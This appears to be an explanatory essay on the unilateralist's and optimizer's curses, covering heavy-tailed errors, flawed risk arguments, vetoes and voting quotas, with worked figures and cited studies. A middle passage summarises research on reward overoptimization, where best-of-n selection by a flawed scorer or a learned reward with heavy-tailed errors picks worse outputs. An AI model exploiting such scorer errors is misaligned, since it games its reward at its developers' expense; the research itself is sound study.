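Errors that cancel out in logarithms don't cancel out in probabilities. If the true chance is 1 percent and two people estimate 0.1 percent and 10 percent, each is wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. Averaging the logarithms of their estimates and converting back gives 1 percent, but averaging the estimates themselves gives about 5 percent.

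The developers in the example are therefore biased in the ordinary sense, because they overstate the risk on average even before any selection. With errors in the odds, half of them would estimate less than 10 percent and half more, but their average estimate would be about 22 percent.

Suppose instead that their probabilities averaged 10 percent, with the same spread in the odds. The median estimate would then be about 2.4 percent, because a few very high estimates would pull up the average. Each developer would go ahead about 35 percent of the time, and at least one would do so 89 percent of the time. A group whose average estimate is right can thus be more dangerous than one whose average is more than double the true risk, because the average of a skewed distribution is a poor guide to how many estimates fall below a limit.

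### When very large errors are common

Under a normal curve, errors of four or more standard deviations in a given direction happen about three times in 100,000. They are much more common when errors are *heavy-tailed*. A convenient example is the Student distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has heavier tails. The tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller.

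With two degrees of freedom, the chance of an error above a large x is roughly 1/(2x²), so doubling x divides the chance by only four. Setting the chance equal to 1/n, as in the rough derivation for normal errors, gives a highest error of about √(n/2). In general, with ν degrees of freedom, the highest error grows like n^(1/ν), whereas for normal errors it grows only like √(2 ln n).

When errors follow a Student distribution with two degrees of freedom, the expected highest error is 3.7 for ten actors, 12.5 for a hundred and 39.6 for a thousand, compared with 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for normal errors. This changes the earlier conclusion that noise matters far more than the number of actors in a large group. For a hundred actors, halving everyone's noise has about the same effect as cutting the group to six if errors are normal, but to about 26 if they follow this Student distribution.

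These numbers give errors in units of the distribution's scale, not its standard deviation, because the variance is infinite with two degrees of freedom. The average squared error of any finite set is finite, but it never settles as the set grows because occasional huge errors keep pushing it up. With one degree of freedom, even the expected highest error is infinite.

The next table shows the chance that at least one of twenty naive actors takes a harmful action. The last column uses Student errors with a scale of one. These are somewhat more spread out in the middle than normal errors, which makes the comparison a little unfair. The third column therefore uses narrower Student errors, with 68 percent falling within one unit of zero, as under the normal curve.

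| V* | Normal errors | Student errors, same middle | Student errors, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| −2 | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| −4 | 0.06% | 29% | 44% |
| −8 | about 1 in 80 trillion | 8% | 14% |

For a mildly harmful action, the shape of the tail hardly matters. At V* = −4, heavy tails raise the chance that at least one of twenty actors goes ahead from about one in 1,600 to almost one in two, or to more than one in four in the fairer comparison. The curse mainly leads to mildly bad actions when tails are thin, because even the most optimistic actor can tell that a terrible action is bad, but it also leads to terrible ones when tails are heavy.

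The expected loss from an action is its harm multiplied by the chance that the harm occurs. In the third column, an action with V* = −8 has an expected loss of 0.68, about 70 percent of the loss from an action with V* = −1. Under normal errors, the expected loss from the worse action is almost zero. If errors have heavy tails, someone who plans only for likely mistakes would miss much of the danger.

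### Can a correction still work?

The best threshold for twenty actors under normal errors is 1.84. If errors instead follow the Student distribution in the last column, using that threshold at V* = −4 reduces the chance of a harmful action only from 44 percent to 25 percent. A higher threshold would reduce it further but block more good actions, and a very favourable estimate may not be much stronger evidence for acting than a moderately favourable one.

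Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and an actor estimates its value at +2. With standard normal errors, there is a 98 percent chance that the action is good. With Student errors of the same scale and two degrees of freedom, the chance is 88 percent. If the estimate is +5, the chance is nearly 100 percent with normal errors but 75 percent with Student errors. At +20, the chance with Student errors is only 57 percent, because the estimate must be wrong by either 19 or 21, and the Student distribution makes errors of those sizes almost equally likely. An actor with an extremely high estimate should therefore suspect the analysis, but a rule of acting whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold would still approve the action.

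Gui, Shao and colleagues studied the same effect in AI systems. A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate many of them, score each with another model and keep the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, assume that true quality has an upper limit and that each score is the true quality plus an independent error. They proved that generating more answers then has one of three results:

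- With normal errors, the quality of the chosen answer keeps rising towards the limit.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the limit.
- With Student errors, it eventually falls back to that of an answer picked at random.

In their simulations with up to 512 answers, quality rose and then fell whenever the Student-t errors had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 answers, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test with too few answers can therefore miss a heavy tail. On real answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation, so a flawed scorer's errors need not have heavy tails.

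A related problem arises with language models. Developers often train them to score highly on a learned reward, with a penalty for moving too far from their original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

### Heavy tails in the true values

Heavy tails have the opposite effect if they are in the true values rather than the errors. In a follow-up to the charity simulations, titotal drew the programmes' true effects from Student distributions with increasingly heavy tails and kept the errors normal. The optimizer's curse weakened, and with very heavy tails the top programme's estimate was close to its true effect. Heavier tails also spread out the true effects, which weakens the curse by itself, so tail shape may not explain all of the improvement. Merely skewing the distribution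 towards good programmes made little difference.

An extreme estimate probably reflects an exceptional programme if true values have heavy tails and errors don't, and an exceptional mistake if the reverse is true. A donor who believes that a few charities are hundreds of times better than the rest therefore can't infer that the curse is harmless unless she also knows that the estimates don't contain errors of the same size.

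Heavy-tailed true values are less reassuring for unilateral action, because they may mean that more of the available actions are disasters, as well as that more are triumphs. Nearly everyone will recognise the disasters if errors have thin tails, but if errors have heavy tails too, more actors will mistake disasters for good actions.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

One source of very large errors is a flaw in the argument behind an estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the chance of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

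P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is unsound and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's estimate.

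Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that flaws are at least this common. One estimate is that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Few of these errors would overturn a paper's conclusion, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

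Experts can leave out something important even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Their range allowed for errors within the model but not for the model itself being wrong. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

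Flawed arguments give the distribution of errors a heavy tail even if ordinary errors are normally distributed. Suppose 99 percent of analyses have errors with a standard deviation of one, and the other 1 percent contain a flaw that raises it to ten. The chance that at least one of twenty actors takes an action with V* = −4 is then 6.7 percent, compared with 0.06 percent if no analyses are flawed. About 99 percent of those who take the action will be relying on a flawed analysis.

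One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible, but when the stated risk is tiny, almost any other figure is higher. The correction therefore matters most for the actors with the lowest estimates, who are also the most likely to go ahead. Suppose one of the five developers thinks its safety analysis has a one-in-five chance of being unsound, and that if it is, the best estimate is the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds 1 percent to the developer's estimate, so the estimate can't fall below the limit however reassuring the analysis is. Under the same assumptions, a developer whose analysis gives 10 percent would only lower its estimate to 9 percent.

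For many AI researchers, then, the adjustment makes little difference. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds similarly to the worry that concern about tiny risks could prohibit almost anything, noting that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

An estimate of a tiny risk can rest on flawed reasoning and still lead to the right decision. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York began operating, physicists put the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of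 safety, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. When they corrected for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

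## When does acting on the most optimistic estimate do net harm, and when does a veto?

Most of the calculations so far have fixed V* below zero and measured how often someone mistakenly acts. Real actors don't know in advance whether an action is good or bad. So to judge the *one-actor rule*, under which an action goes ahead if at least one actor favours it, we also have to count the good actions it lets through.

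As in the calculation of the best threshold, suppose that true values and errors each follow a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, so half the possible actions are good. The actors here are naive. The value of a rule is the average V* it yields per opportunity, counting zero when nobody acts. We can work it out in four steps:

1. An actor holds back if V* plus its error is below zero. In other words, V* is lower than the error with its sign reversed.
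2. With n actors, nobody acts only if V* is lower than all n reversed errors. V* and the reversed errors are n + 1 independent draws from the same curve, so V* is the lowest with probability 1/(n + 1).
3. When V* is the lowest, it is on average as far below zero as the highest of n + 1 draws is above zero.
4. If somebody acted every time, the average gain would be zero. The rule improves on this only by avoiding losses when everyone holds back, so its value is the expected highest of n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

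This gives 0.282 for one actor, 0.282 for two, 0.257 for three and 0.233 for four.

### Why a second actor makes no difference

We can see why the first two values are equal by comparing two rules for a pair of actors. Under the first rule, the action happens if either actor approves. Under the second, it happens only if both do. If both approve, each rule yields V*. If only one approves, the first rule yields V* and the second yields nothing. The two rules' yields therefore always add up to the total for two actors whose decisions count separately, which averages 2 × 0.282. Because good and bad actions are symmetric here, the two rules have equal value, so each is worth 0.282.

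Adding a second actor changes the outcome only when it approves and the first refuses, and the actions taken in those cases are worth zero on average. Adding a third changes the outcome only when it approves and the other two refuse. Two refusals outweigh one approval, so the actions this adds have negative value on average, and the expected value of acting on the most optimistic estimate falls.

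*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives a more general result by comparing a "polyarchy", in which either of two people can accept a project, with a "hierarchy", in which both must accept it. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. The polyarchy does better if the projects on which the two people disagree are worth having on average, and otherwise the hierarchy does better.

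For example, suppose half of all projects gain $1 million and half lose $1 million. Two people judge each project independently, and each accepts 90 percent of the good projects and 20 percent of the bad ones. They disagree about 18 percent of the good projects and 32 percent of the bad ones, so a disputed project is more likely to be bad. Requiring both to agree yields an average of $385,000 per project considered, compared with $315,000 if either can accept. If each person instead accepted 80 percent of the good projects and 10 percent of the bad ones, requiring both to agree would yield $315,000, and letting either accept would yield $385,000.

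### What are such actions worth on average?

In a very large group, somebody almost always acts, so the value of the one-actor rule approaches the mean of the prior, which is the average value of all the available actions. The table shows this for three different means.

| Number of actors | Average action worth −1 | Average action worth 0 | Average action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
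| 2 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| 10 | −0.36 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| 100 | −0.78 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

In this model, the one-actor rule does worse than never acting only if the actions are bad on average. With a single naive actor, it does worse if the average action is worth less than about −0.87. With five, that threshold rises to about −0.36, so the more people who can act, the better the average action has to be for the rule to beat never acting.

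If the average action is good, the curse does little harm. With a mean of +1, five naive actors do only 0.05 worse than they would with perfect knowledge. They also do slightly better than one actor alone, because someone will usually notice a good action that the others have missed.

### When any actor can block

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one actor can "spoil" an action that needs everyone's cooperation. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything except one giantess does, so Baldr has to stay. Similarly, a treaty may need every signatory to ratify it before it takes effect.

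Under this *unanimity rule*, the most pessimistic estimate decides. If V* is positive, an actor wrongly blocks the action when its error is below −V*. When errors are symmetric around zero, each actor avoids this mistake with probability F(V*), so the chance that at least one of n actors blocks a good action is:

1 − F(V*)ⁿ

When any actor can veto, the earlier formula applies with the sign of V* reversed. Five actors block an action worth +1 in 57.8 percent of cases, and ten block it in 82.2 percent. But a group of five would unanimously approve an action worth −1 only about once in 10,000 times.

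If the average action is worth zero, the unanimity rule and the one-actor rule have the same value, which is 0.21 with five actors. Five naive actors take five sixths of all actions under the one-actor rule, which gains by avoiding the few that look bad to everyone. They take only one sixth under the unanimity rule, which gains by taking the few that look good to everyone.

When the average action is worth +1, five actors with vetoes gain 0.78 per opportunity, compared with 1.03 if any of them can act alone. When it is worth −1, they gain 0.03 with vetoes and lose 0.22 without them. In this symmetric model, letting any actor act alone is better than giving each a veto whenever the average action is good, and worse whenever it is bad.

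Bostrom and colleagues' main real-world example of vetoes is the United Nations Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block any non-procedural resolution. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria.

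The 57.8 percent figure doesn't apply to the council because, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests rather than different estimates of the common good. Governments often appeal to the common good when they use the veto. In 2011, the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would have hindered peace talks. But a government protecting an ally could give the same reason, so a veto and its official explanation can't show that the curse was responsible.

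Treaty ratification has the same difficulty. A country may refuse because the treaty would burden it more than the others, and its estimate of the treaty's value to itself could then be accurate.

Investment funds are a cleaner test, because all of a fund's managers presumably want it to make money. Csaszar's *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012) used mutual funds to test a model of how a group's way of making decisions affects its mistakes. *When Consensus Hurts the Company*, which summarises evidence of this kind, reports that funds that required unanimity tended to miss good investments, while those whose managers could act independently tended to buy stocks that did badly. The model predicts this pattern, although funds that choose different rules may also differ in other ways.

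### When gains and losses are lopsided

The normal curve treats large gains and large losses as equally common, which does not fit start-up investing. An investor can lose at most the money they put in, while a rare success may return it many times over.

In *Catching outliers*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found that major venture capital firms let a single partner "champion" an early-stage investment, even if the other partners are unconvinced. The firms say they do this to avoid missing exceptional companies. For later-stage investments, they use a more conventional majority vote. Malenko and colleagues explain the single-champion rule with a model in which each partner learns about different aspects of a company, and the best companies excel in some respects even if they are flawed in others. A lone supporter may then know something the others don't, rather than having made the largest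 error.

Acting on the most optimistic estimate can do better than allowing a veto when a success gains far more than a failure loses. In a made-up example, five partners consider start-ups that each need $1 million. Two in a hundred would return $100 million, and the rest nothing. Each partner independently recognises 40 percent of the winners and mistakes 10 percent of the losers for winners. If one supporter is enough, the firm backs 92 percent of the winners and 41 percent of the losers, and gains an average of $1.4 million per proposal. If all five must agree, it backs only 1 percent of the winners and gains an average of about $20,000.

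With the gains and losses reversed, 98 of a hundred possible actions would each gain $1 million, and the other two would each lose $99 million. Each of five actors recognises 40 percent of the disasters and wrongly objects to 10 percent of the good actions. If one supporter is enough, 99 percent of the disasters go ahead, and the average loss is about $1 million per possible action. If any actor can veto, only 8 percent of the disasters go ahead. The vetoes also stop 41 percent of the good actions, but the average gain is still about $0.4 million per possible action.

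### Has unilateral action mostly been good?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under it, people who want to serve the common good, and who could each take or block an action alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the main objection, which is historical. It argues that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the costs, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. It says that people already understand the dangers where special caution is justified, as with weapons technology, and recommends arguing about specific harms instead of applying a general principle.

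The essay's examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna hospital wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It also mentions Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

Some of these examples fit the model badly. Slaveholders and Nazis were not trying to estimate the same common good as Tubman and Schindler, so their opposition was not evidence that the rescuers had misjudged it. Petrov's decision not to pass on a warning that could have led to a nuclear attack was closer to a veto than to a unilateral action. Semmelweis fits better, because his critics also wanted fewer patients to die, but his case still departs from the model because he could try handwashing in one clinic, count the deaths and stop if it failed.

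Bostrom and colleagues themselves write that if we "backtest" their principle on history, it is "not at all clear" that following it would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access presumably thought that leaking it would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept it secret. In their 2013 working paper, they also say that the principle might have required Galileo to stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they call embarrassing.

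Including more people in the imagined vote could avoid the awkward result in Ellsberg's case, since many Americans outside the government might have supported the leak. But outsiders may not know enough to judge. In the working paper's example, a few scientists discover how to make HIV spread through the air. They can't ask the public whether to publish the method without revealing it. They could instead imagine how an informed public would vote, but they might easily imagine the answer they wanted.

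A reader of the LessWrong essay argued instead that neither case meets the model's assumption of shared aims. The Church and Galileo had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed. On this view, neither case is a counterexample to the model, but the model also applies to fewer real disputes, because many of them involve differences in values as well as in estimates.

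### What would the record look like if the curse were real?

The curse can be present even when most past unilateral actions were good. In the symmetric model, where half of all possible actions are good, 75 percent of the actions a single naive actor takes are good. With five naive actors, the figure falls to about 60 percent. The actions somebody takes are still worth +0.25 on average, but the group would have done better if only one actor had been able to act.

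If the historical objection is right, unilateral action has been better than inaction, but people may still have acted alone too often or too rarely.

Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that the record is as good as it looks, because successes may be more memorable than failures if they are larger, even if they are rarer. This is plausible, but memory can also make the record look worse than it is. Austin's rabbits are famous because they did so much damage, and people don't remember good ideas that their inventors were too cautious to try.

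It can also be hard to say whether an action was a success. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and a bomb of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb, so he told his colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

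Second, Bostrom and colleagues reply that other forces may have discouraged unilateral action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for them. For example, scholars in the past may have been far too deferential to authority. If so, the curse could have done good overall while still being a bias.

In the model, correcting for the curse makes people too cautious if fear of punishment already holds them back enough. Suppose this fear keeps each of five actors from acting unless their estimate is above 1.13, the best threshold. At least one of them will then take an action worth +1 about 95 percent of the time. If they learn about the curse and add another 1.13 to their threshold, this falls to 42 percent. The working paper compares such a reform, which adds the correction but leaves the fear in place, to replacing only one of a pair of old shoes.

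The two sides therefore disagree about how much pressure to conform remains. The LessWrong essay argues it is still strong, citing social loyalty, lawsuits, and the loss of funding and promotion. Bostrom and colleagues think it has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and being first. Both could be right about different fields. A junior researcher who challenges a senior colleague may need encouragement to act alone, while a laboratory racing to publish a dangerous method may need to be discouraged from doing so.

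The working paper gives a third reply, which the 2016 article omits. It suggests that acting alone may have been unwise given what people knew, but that humanity was lucky. Such luck would be unlikely to last over thousands of independent decisions, but the paper replies that the decisions may not have been independent. If they all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well, they amounted to a single large bet. However, this reply could explain away almost any good record.

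Even a reliably good record may not apply to new technology. Another reader of the essay suggested that the curse could be "good until it suddenly isn't", because inventions can now have worldwide and irreversible effects. Someone else replied that people in every age could have said the same. They disagree about the prior mean for a new kind of action, and the average for past cases such as printing presses and trade routes may be a poor guide to it.

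Reversibility matters even for less extreme actions. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder, but still present, when others can undo an action. People waste resources on undoing mistakes, they may not notice the harm until it has happened, and actors who disagree may keep reversing each other's work.

### Do institutions already deal with the curse?

Armstrong thinks existing institutions often limit the curse, and the aerosol example shows why. Many cities could afford to release the particles, so the simple model implies that one of them almost certainly would. But he thinks a city would be very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objected. Countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations, during which they also share information and compare estimates.

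He thinks society benefits from entrepreneurs' excessive optimism. Most new businesses that other people consider worthless probably are. The curse is therefore a good warning to an individual founder, who will probably fail, but not a good reason to discourage founders in general. Like the venture capital firm, society can afford many failed start-ups for the few that succeed, provided that founders and investors bear most of the losses.

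Armstrong's example of a case without that protection is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and regulate pollution. If the product's designer underestimated the harm, nobody else was likely to stop it, so the designer should have been much more careful. Armstrong draws a similar distinction between small and very large technology companies today. A government can usually regulate a small company's harmful product after its release. A very large company can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to remove a popular product, even if it badly harms some group.

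Armstrong's argument is weakest for decisions that cross borders. Bostrom and colleagues note that without an international rule, obeying national laws only moves the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to allow the action.

### Different estimates or a race?

Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether further development is good on average. Matthew Barnett, commenting in 2025 on the post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argued that AI developers were moving quickly because they had different estimates of the risks and benefits, not because they were in a coordination trap, in which each would prefer everyone to slow down but fears that the others won't. He reasoned that an unsafe system could kill its makers along with everyone else, and that the benefits of a safe one would be widely shared. He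 later added that the unilateralist's curse is worrying mainly when an action's true value is negative, and that regulators with vetoes could block beneficial progress.

Barnett is right that the curse does most of its damage through harmful actions, and that vetoes are subject to a similar curse. But developers who have the same stakes and disagree about the facts are the kind of actors Bostrom and colleagues model, so the curse can arise without a coordination trap. Another participant similarly said that the least worried developers raise the risk for everyone.

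Barnett also suggested, as a test, that if developers wanted everyone to slow down, they would be lobbying for it. He knew of no such lobbying. Three leading developers called for strict limits in December 2026, which is some evidence against his view that there is no trap.

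## How many actors should have to agree?

Letting any one actor go ahead and giving every actor a veto are the two extremes of a family of rules. Under each rule, a group acts if at least k of its n members are in favour, so the k-th highest estimate decides. If each member is in favour with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that exactly j of them are in favour is:

n!/(j!(n − j)!) · pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

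Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add these terms from j = k to j = n to get the chance that the group acts. For five naive actors, p is 0.159 if V* is −1 and 0.841 if V* is +1. The last column below gives the average gain per opportunity when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution.

| Supporters required, out of five | Harmful action taken (V* = −1) | Good action missed (V* = +1) | Average gain |
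|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.21 |

Requiring a second supporter keeps the chance of the harmful action only slightly above the 15.9 percent it would be with a single actor. The chance of missing the good action stays small, rising from one in 10,000 to about one in 360. To get the same protection under the one-actor rule, all five actors would have to reduce the standard deviation of their errors by 43 percent.

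Requiring a second supporter helps most when mistakes are rare, because two are then unlikely to occur together. At V* = −2, it lowers the chance of the harmful action from 10.9 to 0.5 percent. With twenty actors and V* = −1, it lowers the chance only from 97 to 85 percent. Requiring two supporters therefore gives less protection as the number of actors grows.

### Why a majority is best when everything is symmetric

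An actor is in favour if V* is higher than the actor's error with its sign reversed. As in the previous section, V* and the n reversed errors are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The number of supporters is the number of reversed errors below V*, so every number from zero to n is equally likely.

With five actors, the average value of an action is −1.27 if no one supports it, −0.64 if one actor does, −0.20 if two do, +0.20 if three do, +0.64 if four do and +1.27 if all five do. The group should take the actions with at least three supporters, because those are worth more than zero on average.

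By the same reasoning, when there are three actors, actions that all three support are worth +1.03 on average and those that exactly two support are worth +0.30. Each case comes up a quarter of the time. Unanimity therefore gains 1.03/4, or 0.257, and a majority vote gains (1.03 + 0.30)/4, or 0.332. The one-actor rule also gains 0.257, by symmetry. If the three actors pooled their estimates and acted when the average was above zero, they would gain 0.345, and with perfect knowledge they would gain 0.399. A single actor deciding alone gains 0.282. Although each voter says only yes or no, a majority vote achieves almost four fifths of pooling's improvement over a single actor.

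When a group of four splits two–two, the action is worth zero on average, so requiring two supporters gives the same expected value as requiring three.

### Majority vote, "tallest decides" and other rules

Bostrom and colleagues compare several ways for five actors to avoid the curse. One is a norm that only the tallest person able to act may decide. Height is unrelated to anyone's estimate, so the norm removes the selection effect. The table gives the results in the symmetric model.

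| Rule for five actors | Harmful action taken (V* = −1) | Good action missed (V* = +1) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act, naively | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| Tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Anyone may act, with the best threshold | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| Pooled estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that "tallest decides" nearly matches the best threshold. That is generous, since the harmful action is about twice as likely under "tallest decides" as under the best threshold. The norm has no bias towards action or inaction, but it ignores four of the five estimates. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and that people are very unlikely to adopt it.

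"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is more favorable to majority votes. The median estimate decides, so one wild estimate has little influence. A vote also reduces the effect of individual biases if these are at least partly independent. Under the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," voters who lose can keep their opinion as long as they don't act on it.

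A group has to communicate to hold a vote, and its members have to accept the result. Scientists have sometimes made similar collective decisions by consensus. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

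When actors can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each imagine the vote and act only if a majority would be in favour. This works if they can predict one another's views, but it gives little help to an actor who knows only her own estimate. If true values average zero and her estimate is +1, she should expect the true value to be about +0.5, and so expect most of the others to be in favour too. She would then act just as a naive actor does. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the norm depends on optimists realising that they are optimists. The others' failure to act may be her best clue that she is one.

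### When the quota should not be a majority

Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five actors judges it correctly 84 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the action is good by 5.3 (0.841/0.159), and each vote against divides them by 5.3. The last column gives the odds if the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

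| Votes in favour, out of five | Odds that the action is good, independent errors | Odds at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 149 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 5 | about 4,200 to 1 | 39 to 1 |

If a bad action loses ten times as much as a good one gains, the group should act only when the odds that the action is good are better than ten to one. It then needs four votes out of five if errors are independent and all five if they are correlated. If a bad action loses a hundred times as much, four independent votes are still enough, but at a correlation of 0.5 even a unanimous vote is too weak. Correlation matters when the group needs strong evidence, because each additional vote adds less evidence when errors are correlated. It doesn't change the best quota when gains and losses are equal, because three votes out of five still make the action more likely to be good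 than bad.

An unfavourable prior also raises the quota. If only one possible action in eleven is good, the odds start at ten to one against, and the group again needs four independent votes. The result is similar in the model with normally distributed values. When the average action is worth −1, five naive actors gain 0.053 per opportunity if they require four supporters, 0.050 if they require three, and 0.031 if they require all five. They lose 0.01 if they require two supporters and 0.22 if they require only one.

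Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, combine the prior and the stakes in one formula. Let H be the odds against the action being good, multiplied by the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If n actors are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the share that should have to agree is:

½ + ln H / (2n · ln(p/(1 − p)))

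When H is 1, this is a simple majority. When H is 100 and p is 0.841, it is 78 percent of five actors, so four must agree. With 101 actors it is 51.4 percent, so 52 must agree. In both cases the supporters need a lead of three votes, which is a much smaller share of the larger group. Sah and Stiglitz similarly found that if both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the best quota moves closer to half as the group grows or its members become more skilled. These results depend on the actors' errors being independent. If most of the voters had relied on the same study, 52 votes against 49 would be weak evidence.

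The two kinds of mistake need not be equally likely. In the previous section's example, venture capital partners recognised 40 percent of the winners and mistook 10 percent of the losers for winners. An approval from such a partner multiplies the odds that an investment is a winner by four, while a refusal is only weak evidence against it. The best quota is then one supporter out of five. In the mirror-image example, where two actions in a hundred were disasters, the best quota is all five.

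*The Unanimity Rule and Extremely Asymmetric Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Danziger, 2016) also notes that unanimity may be best when the stakes are very unequal. American federal juries must be unanimous to convict, and NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization use unanimity for sensitive issues.

If some actors are more reliable than others, giving them equal votes wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush show that each vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for someone who is right 95 percent of the time and 0.85 for someone who is right 70 percent of the time. When H is 1, one person of the first kind should outvote three of the second, but not four. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the result to people whose accuracy differs between good and bad actions.

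### Deciding one after another

In the committees considered so far, everyone assesses every action. Sah and Stiglitz compare committees with hierarchies and polyarchies, in which people assess a project one after another. A hierarchy stops at the first refusal and a polyarchy at the first approval. A hierarchy therefore reaches the same outcomes as unanimity, and a polyarchy the same outcomes as the one-actor rule, but with fewer assessments. At V* = −1, a hierarchy of five people makes 1.2 assessments on average and a polyarchy of five makes 3.6, compared with five for a committee. At V* = 1, the averages for the hierarchy and the polyarchy are swapped. If each assessment takes a lot of time or money, making fewer of them can outweigh the better decisions of a majority vote. If the number of assessments doesn't matter, a committee with the right quota does at least as well as either.

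The comparison also changes if people adjust their standards to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, first assume fixed error rates. A worse mix of projects then favours the hierarchy, which rejects more projects. They then let each firm or office choose how high an estimate must be before it approves a project. Firms in a polyarchy choose a stricter standard, partly because a project that reaches them may already have been rejected elsewhere. In an example with equal gains and losses and evenly spread errors, the polyarchy does better when *fewer* than half the projects are good. With strict standards, it accepts fewer bad projects while still giving good ones a second chance.

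### Can unanimity cause the mistakes it is meant to prevent?

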